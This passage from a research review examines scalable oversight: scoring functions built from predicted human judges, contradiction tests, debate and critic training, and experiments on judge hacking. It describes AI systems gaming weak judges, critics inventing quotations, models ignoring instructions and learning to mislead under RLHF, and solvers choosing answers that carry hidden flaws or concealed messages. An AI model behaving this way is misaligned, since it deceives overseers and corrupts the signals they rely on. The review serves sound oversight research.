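Barstad would also limit the questions that a function can put to the predicted judges. If systems could write their own questions, a function could give zero to any argument that the predicted judges say concludes that P and NP are different. Systems would instead choose from a fixed list of perhaps 40 general questions, such as whether a term is ambiguous. If the list were too short, systems could propose additions, and the predicted judges would say whether a new question seemed to target a narrow topic.

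He would also hide the topic from the function. The part that scores a single step wouldn't get any information about the rest of the network. It might not even get the step itself, only which template the step follows and what judges would probably say about it. The part that scores the whole network would get each step's score and how the steps connect, but not their content. In the sorting case, neither part's input would show whether the argument was for or against the program.

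Finally, rival systems could try to simplify a proposed function. If a shorter version gives different results for only a handful of conclusions, the extra code may be there to favour those conclusions. It might instead handle a real exception, so this is grounds for suspicion, not proof. Barstad compares a biased function to a bowl that leaks only on Sunday afternoons, which should be harder to make than one that never leaks.

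The comparison is persuasive for a bias that somebody has to write into the function, but less so for a mistake that the judges share. The simplest function accepts whatever careful judges accept, including their mistakes. Correcting a shared mistake would take extra code to pick out the cases where the judges go wrong, and the limits on length discourage extra code, so a function that repeats the mistake is easier to write than one that corrects it.

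Barstad gives three explanations, which can occur together, for why a function might have little wiggle room: it picks out reliable human judgements, it reasons its own way to favoured conclusions, or it has a bias written into it. He hopes to establish the first by making the other two impractical. But he leaves out a fourth explanation, that the judges could be consistently wrong in the same direction, and none of his limits on the function would rule that out.

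### Repeating the test one level up

The limits might themselves leave room for bias, so Barstad would test them in the same way as the functions. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* outlines the procedure, which involves two sets:

- *S* is the set of scoring functions that obey the limits and have little wiggle room of their own.
- *A* is the set of arguments to which at least one function in *S* gives a high score.

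AI systems then search *A* for arguments with contradictory conclusions, even if different functions approved them. If one permitted function approves an argument for a claim and another approves an argument against it, the limits are too loose, because whoever writes the function can choose the conclusion.

Suppose that the limits allow two functions for judging the flawed sorting program:

| | Argument for the program, with "list" in two senses | Argument against it, from the list of twelve numbers |
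|---|---|---|
| Function 1: asks about reused terms, admits arguments about single lists | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Function 2: doesn't ask about reused terms, requires every step to hold for all lists | 0.914 | 0 |

On this question, each function approves only one side, so both pass the first test and belong to *S*. The second test detects the problem that the first missed, because Function 1 approves one argument and Function 2 approves the other, so *A* contains both.

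The designer now has to tighten the limits, and the choice of limits determines which conclusion remains. If every function must include a question about reused terms, Function 2 is excluded or its score changes, and only the correct conclusion remains. If every function must instead require steps to hold for all lists, Function 1 is excluded and only the false conclusion remains. *A* is consistent in both cases. The second test can therefore show that the limits allow bias, but passing it doesn't show that the remaining conclusion is true.

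Barstad would try to settle such cases by comparing many sets of limits, some looser and some stricter. If he is right about which limits discourage bias, the permitted functions should increasingly agree as the limits tighten, even about claims that nobody can test. In the example, a designer who tried both kinds of limit would see the conclusion flip and would have good reason to distrust at least one kind.

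Agreement between scoring functions would be more convincing if they were independent. All of them use predictions of what people would say, so a mistake in the predictions could lead every function to the same false conclusion. Using several prediction models built in different ways might reveal the mistakes of any one model, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that the people make, since a good model of those people should reproduce it.

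### The charge of circularity

The procedure may look circular. If designers could trust AI systems to write functions that separate good human judgements from bad ones, they could presumably trust the systems to answer questions directly. Barstad raises this objection himself and thinks it may be the most glaring one.

He replies that the designers don't need to trust the systems that write the functions. They can reward some systems for writing functions with little wiggle room and others for finding contradictions. A contradiction counts against a function no matter who wrote it, and the designers can recognise one without knowing the truth. They must check that the two conclusions use every term in the same sense and do contradict each other, but this is much easier than finding out which is correct.

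This answers the simple form of the objection. The critic who said that avoiding contradictions isn't enough raised a harder version, asking why limits set by people should make a consistent function more trustworthy if those people don't really understand what they're doing. Barstad's answer is to apply the test one level up, then if necessary to test the rules for setting limits, and so on. Each level can reveal mistakes in the level below. But the top level always depends on people's own assumption that their limits make it harder to favour falsehoods than to identify good judgements.

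At every level, the result also depends on whether the systems searching for contradictions really tried. Barstad requires this effort instead of honest authors. That does seem easier to achieve, because developers can measure and reward a score but can't measure honesty. It is still demanding, because a system could try to get people to accept one particular falsehood by reporting thousands of contradictions about other things and none about that one. If every searcher did the same for that falsehood, the function would pass at both levels.

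### Comparing truthful and deceptive arguments

Some researchers have measured something similar. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also have a system argue for both answers to a question in separate sessions. They then calculate what they call the agent score difference:

agent score difference = ln(*p*ₜ) − ln(*p*_f)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*_f is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive difference means the system scores higher by arguing for the true answer.

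They prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy because accuracy can make a useless method look good. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever it said would be right just as often without supervising anything. This judge's score difference is zero, because they would have believed the system just as fully if it had defended the wrong answer. Barstad's test would also catch this judge, who gives a perfect score to both sides.

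The two measures come apart in other cases. The table uses a pass mark of one half for Barstad's test.

| Belief in the true answer after a truthful argument | Belief in the false answer after a deceptive argument | Agent score difference | Barstad's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | Fails, both sides pass the mark |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.20 | Passes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.20 | Passes |

In the last row, the judge is badly wrong and the agent score difference is negative, but Barstad's test can't distinguish this case from the one above it. An experimenter who doesn't know which answer is true can calculate only the size of the difference, not its sign, and the size is 2.20 in both rows. A designer could use the agent score difference to choose a scoring function on questions with known answers, then use Barstad's test to look for problems on the rest.

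Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and three stronger models argued, two of which sometimes had a calculator that the judge didn't have. The researchers reported their results using a Brier-score version of the measure, which simplifies to 2 × (*p*ₜ − *p*_f). Halving their figures therefore gives the average gap in the judge's belief.

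| Method | Agent score difference | Average gap in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Judge alone, with no arguments | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

Debate did best, but it beat a judge who heard no arguments by only seven to nine points. That is a modest result from 100 easy questions and one judge, and the researchers describe the experiment as small and demonstrative. The low figures for consultancy are more striking. The researchers suspect that a judge who can converse with a consultant is easier to manipulate, but the consultants also worked from different written instructions than the other systems, which may explain part of the gap.

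Both tests assume that the system seriously tries to argue the false side. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues simply instructed models to defend wrong answers, and acknowledge that their results depend on models imitating deception reasonably well. They report averages, which can hide a rare but disastrous failure, and leave a worst-case version for later work. Barstad's test is stricter about rare failures, because a system fails it with a single contradiction.

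His test is less useful for debate. When two copies of a system write their arguments at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is being tested. The judge's probabilities for the two answers sum to one, so they can't both be above one half. Even a judge who tossed a coin would appear to have no wiggle room. To find a contradiction, experimenters would have to run the debate several times, with different debaters or arguments, and see whether the winning answer changes.

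Developers can use contradictions to train a system as well as to test a scoring function. In consistency training, they reward a model for answers that fit together, without telling it which answers are right. AISI cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for sets of answers that predicted each other well and contained few logical contradictions. The model performed nearly as well as models trained on known answers.

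This is encouraging evidence that consistency can lead a model towards the truth when it already knows a lot. But the problems were short and had obvious variants, such as a statement and its contrapositive ("if it rained, the street is wet" and "if the street isn't wet, it didn't rain"). For harder questions, the model would have to discover which other questions matter. AISI notes that nobody knows whether consistency on a fixed number of questions is enough to make a model consistent overall, and warns that some methods of this kind could lead to misalignment. Barstad's test has a similar gap, since a search that finds no contradiction among a million claims might find one in the next million.

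### Harmful choices among equally good answers

A scoring function that never approves a falsehood can still leave an AI system free to do harm. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts every list, along with an argument that it does. Thousands of programs would satisfy the request, and a system with a harmful aim could choose one that also gives an attacker a way into the computer. The argument would be sound and deserve its high score. There would be no good argument that the program fails to sort some list, because it does sort every list.

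Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute call this the exploitable search problem. It arises whenever a request has many good answers and a system can choose between them to serve another purpose, such as hiding messages for later use. The developer could also demand an argument that the program contains no security flaw. That would cover security flaws, but people can only demand arguments about dangers they have thought of.

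The institute's researchers would prefer the system to choose among good answers at random, and in 2025 they proposed a game to encourage this. The first player secretly picks a test for some harmful feature, and the second player then produces an answer. The first player wins if the answer has the feature and the first player can produce a similar answer that scores about as well without it. Otherwise, the second player wins. The second player's best defence is to vary its answers so that it doesn't favour any avoidable feature.

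The guarantee is weak. If harmful answers are mostly good answers with a flaw that someone could easily remove, and computing power is unlimited, the game ensures that at least half of the answers are harmless. The researchers don't know how well it would work with realistic amounts of computation. One commenter objected that the first player could also use tests that flag *harmless* answers, which would push even a well-behaved system to produce harmful ones about half the time. The researchers replied that harmful features are harder to combine without being noticed, so the two kinds of test aren't equally useful to the first player.

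The same commenter preferred to penalise a system for straying from what a careful person would have written. That would discourage strange choices directly, without a game. The researchers thought it would limit the system to roughly human ability and require more work from skilled people than they wanted to assume.

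## Whether the score still works when systems are trained to maximise it

A designer can measure how often a scoring function approves false claims by testing it on ordinary arguments. Once developers reward a system for high scores, that error rate can change greatly, even if the function and the judges stay the same.

Suppose that one in 50 of the arguments a system writes for the flawed sorting program exploits a mistake that the engineer, the student and the lawyer all make, and that these arguments outscore the rest. If the system submits the first argument it writes, it wins approval for a false claim 2% of the time. If it writes ten and submits the highest-scoring one, that rises to 18%, and with a hundred it rises to 87%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds. Each round makes high-scoring kinds of argument more common, so a kind that was rare at first can come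 to make up nearly everything the system writes. This can happen even if the system doesn't understand why these arguments score well or mean to deceive anyone.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on two small models trained on school mathematics problems. Their only reward was the approval of a judge, another AI model that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The table shows the results for the smaller solver, which has half a billion parameters, under four of the judges.

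| Judge | Chance of scoring a right solution above a wrong one, before training | Wrong solutions accepted: before → late in training | Solver's accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

All four judges could sort the solver's ordinary work fairly well, but two of them ended up accepting almost anything. When Wang rewarded the same solver for right answers instead, its accuracy ended at 32%, so the judges' rewards caused the falls to 2% and 9%. Across all 12 combinations of solver and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose more than four percentage points above its starting point.

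One of the accepted solutions adds up how many pictures three children drew. It correctly finds that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the table accepted it. The solution has no obvious trick, and the lawyer would spot the mistake at once if she saw the last sum by itself.

In Wang's experiment, judge hacking seemed to depend more on the judge's own skill than on the gap in ability between judge and solver, which some researchers suspect is the main factor. Judges that sorted solutions better at the start accepted fewer wrong ones later, and in one planned comparison the judge with the larger lead over its solver was hacked 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations of judge and solver are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than its solver, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems far more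 capable than their judges.

### Training for approval and training for debate

Steiner expected systems trained for human approval to learn to deceive, and by 2024 this had experimental support. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (by Wen, Zhong and colleagues) shows that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually wrong answers.

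In the same year, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried to make a system's reasoning easier to check by repeatedly training models to write solutions that a small checking model could evaluate (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this method aims for legible reasoning, not true conclusions. Legibility still helps a judge, who is more likely to find a mistake in an argument she can follow.

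Anthropic's 2023 experiments with debate training didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got better results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one, then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

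They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on people's verdicts from earlier debate experiments and used it as the judge. Of the training experiments described here, this one comes closest to using Barstad's predicted verdicts as a reward, although the judge imitated people in general and not any particular person. The fine-tuning was necessary because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, when the consultants were right only half the time.

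With training, the debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The researchers also trained consultants, who became more persuasive without making the judge any more accurate. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while trained consultants quoted less. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted text repeated quotes from their first.

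Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Debaters who did well with the first judge also did well with the second (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade one particular judge. A designer could run this check without knowing the right answers, but it would miss arguments that exploit a mistake both judges make.

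It is less clear that debaters helped by refuting each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading opposing cases from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The opponent may matter more during training, when a debater who makes unsupported claims has to compete with one who quotes the text.

The same experiment compared three ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward. Debaters trained on the plain probability narrowly beat those trained on its logarithm or on the logit, which earlier experiments had used. The comparison shows which reward trains debaters to win, but a designer would also need to know which one leads to accurate verdicts.

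### Adding a critic to the training

Kenton and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on competition mathematics. The solver was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed throughout. In some training runs the judge saw only the solution, and in others it also read a critic's attack on the solution. The critic was the same model as the solver and was trained at the same time.

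The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth. Let *a* be the number of right solutions accepted, *b* right ones rejected, *c* wrong ones accepted and *d* wrong ones rejected. Then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.77. If training teaches the solver to get 24 of the wrong solutions accepted, the MCC falls to 0.14, but the number of accepted solutions rises from 66 to 87. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

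This is roughly what happened without a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers.

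Kenton and colleagues care more about the steadiness than about the two extra points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then. However, to keep the game between solver and critic stable, they made each training update a quarter the size of those in the runs without a critic, and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Some of the steadiness may come from this gentler training. A run without a critic at the same slower pace would help to show how much.

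Without a critic, the solver learned to add text that swayed the judge but didn't improve the mathematics. The most common such habit appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic didn't show the same habits late in training, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was faulty.

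Training may teach a system to ignore admission rules that appear only in its instructions. The critic's usual instructions were to confirm right solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because it earned more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. It kept to the word limit because it lost reward for exceeding it. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it also learned to ignore the instruction and solved the problems, since right answers were the easier way to win. The researchers regard this as a mild test, and a system that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

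In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Perhaps the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. An opponent that can identify a wrong argument may still have trouble convincing the judge that it is wrong.

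### A useful reward and an unreliable test

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in a similar way, with more mixed results. The solver became more accurate at mathematics, as Carro and colleagues also report in their survey of earlier work, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker AI judge with spurious objections.

The solver can improve even while the judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A right solution still earns three times as much reward on average, so training still favours right solutions. But anyone using the same verdicts to decide which solutions to trust would reject 70% of the right ones. A score can therefore remain a useful reward after it has become a poor test of individual answers, so a designer who wants to use it for both purposes has to check it for both.

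Kenton and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between the two experiments. The starting model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of their easier problems, and they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), apparently to leave it room to improve. But the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues also exploited its judge when it had no word limit. They think debate training will probably end in judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

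A weaker judge makes the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning at length, the critic bluffed and invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply greatly improved the weakened judge's accuracy, nearly to that of the normal judge with a critic alone. The solver's replies were also often aggressive, so the improvement didn't come from a more honest exchange. Early tests with the normal judge showed no benefit from a reply. Automatically checking quotations against the solution would have blocked the invented ones.

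### When a critic is worth adding

Elasky and colleagues studied, without training any models, when a critic would make a weak judge's verdicts more accurate, since those verdicts could later serve as rewards. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution rather than having to attack it.

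The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything does badly on this measure. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself rather than just summarising what others said.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself: without → with a critic |
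|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Debate mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, cutting these errors by 7 to 10 percentage points in the successful pairings. This is especially valuable if the verdicts are used as rewards.

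A designer could measure both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers. But the rule is based on only five pairings, so it is a plausible hypothesis at best. The conditions also tended to hold for the more capable models, so general ability might explain the results. The first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Training could also remove the advantage. Critics in this experiment agreed with solutions they thought were right, so their disagreement was informative. Once a critic has learned to object to everything, as the trained critics of Kenton and colleagues nearly did, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to rely on the objection's content.

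Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study training in 2026. For each question, its researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and sometimes 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 a question. An AI judge scored every combination. They could then calculate what would happen if a system wrote *n* solutions and submitted the best-scoring one. If the pool holds *N* solutions and a particular one ranks *r*th from the bottom, the chance of submitting it is

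(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

For the top solution of 50, this is 2% when *n* is 1 and 18% when *n* is 10, as in the sorting example above.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Showing the judge a critique removed this effect. On visual puzzles, the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a score can still work under this much selection. Adding the solver's reply helped on both kinds of problem but hurt on formal proofs.

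Choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference compared with using ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, whose early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with none, and who concluded that solver and critic have to train together. Both could be right, because picking the best of ten solutions finds only weaknesses that the model already hits fairly often, and an ordinary critic may be enough to expose those. Training over many rounds can develop habits that the original model would almost never show, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter them. The Arcadia experiment also covered only 28 questions in its main analysis, and its researchers warn that it could have missed small benefits from better critiques.

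### Whether anything marks out people who are hard to fool

The 2026 training experiments used AI judges because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people could provide. Human judges might stay more accurate under such training. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debates improved people's accuracy but not that of most weaker AI judges. Barstad's scheme, however, needs a way to identify the specific conditions under which people are hard to fool.

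The detective debates run by Liu and colleagues provide evidence on two of the more obvious conditions, confidence and experience. Of the 369 judges, 107 gave one of the two highest confidence ratings, and fewer than half of these named the culprit. In the debates with altered speeches, each extra point of confidence came with about 19% higher odds of siding with the altered speaker (95% confidence interval 0% to 42%). On that estimate, a judge with a 50% chance of siding with the altered speaker would have a 63% chance if she were three points more confident.

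People who said they had judged debates, taken part in them, read detective stories or heard of the bias used in the speeches were no more accurate than others. None of these experiences consistently protected them against the altered style either.

This counts against a scoring function that uses confidence or stated experience to find reliable judges of free-form arguments, but much less against Barstad's full proposal. The judges had to decide who committed a crime after reading whole speeches in ordinary prose, most of which wouldn't have fit his templates. Someone who is sure that a small logical step is valid may well have better grounds for it than someone who is sure who stole a necklace. Barstad would also identify careful judges by how rarely they contradict themselves, which the study didn't measure.

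Training creates a further problem for weights based on confidence. If confident agreement counts for more, a system can raise its score by making judges feel sure, whether or not it gives them better reasons. An argument can't change a weight based on a past test, but the system can still learn which judges to convince. In the earlier illustration, the engineer's weight of 3 made her approval alone enough to pass. A system trained on that score would gain nothing by persuading the student or the lawyer, and would learn to exploit whatever mistakes the engineer makes. With more even weights, the system would have to fool more people, but less careful judges would also count for more.

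### Restricting the steps during training

The experiment closest to Barstad's restrictions had a discouraging result. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, told it to write its solution as numbered steps, each with a limited number of characters, and penalised it for breaking the format. They hoped the judge would find small steps easier to check. The solver's accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and later fell faster. The researchers suspect the format took up effort the solver needed for the mathematics, but they didn't examine the solutions closely enough to find out.

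The test covers only one part of Barstad's proposal. The solver could write anything within a step, and the judge saw all the steps together, knew the question, and gave a single verdict on the final answer. Under Barstad's rules, an incorrect total in the solution about the children's pictures would get its own verdict, and one rejected step could be enough to reject the whole argument.

Templates should make training less dangerous because the system can choose only what goes in the blanks, not the tone, emphasis or order. A smaller share of its arguments will fool the judges, but training gives it more attempts. If one in 10,000 completed templates would fool the judges, a system that tries a million will find about 100 that do, and a single false step can support a false conclusion.

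Another result from Kenton and colleagues is relevant to how many templates to allow. A solver trained on a judge's approval earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on the ones it had practised. The gap between new and practised problems was much larger when the solver was trained on right answers instead. The researchers explain that the judge makes similar mistakes across problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If one of Barstad's few general templates had a weakness, a system that discovered it on one topic could exploit it on all the others.

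Barstad's answer is to keep revising the rules during testing as systems find ways around them. These experiments didn't try this, since their judges and rules stayed fixed while the systems trained. His test of asking for arguments on both sides could show when a revision is needed. By late in training, Wang's two weakest judges accepted 99% of wrong solutions, so a designer who asked for solutions with two different answers to the same problem would almost always have seen both accepted. The strongest judge in the table accepted about half of the wrong solutions, so the designer would have had to ask for several different wrong answers to be fairly sure of catching the flaw in the judge.
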